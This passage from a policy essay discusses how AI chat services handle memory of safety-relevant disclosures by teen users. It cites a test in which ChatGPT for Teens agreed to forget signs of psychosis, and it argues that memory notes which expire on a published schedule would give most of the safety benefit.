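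A similar conflict arose in tests of ChatGPT for Teens when a tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants companies to treat such requests as relevant to safety. That seems right for a 13-year-old with those symptoms, but if the system has misread an adult, the same policy could lead it to treat the adult's correction as further evidence of risk.

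An expiry date reduces the conflict because it clears mistaken notes without the user having to ask. In the illustrative decay model, the case for withholding dangerous detail lasted nearly three weeks after a strong trigger and about five hours after a weaker one. If those figures are roughly right, a note that expired after a few weeks would provide most of the safety benefit of a permanent one. A company could also publish the expiry period at little risk, since most people in acute danger would no longer be in that state after waiting several weeks for a note to expire.
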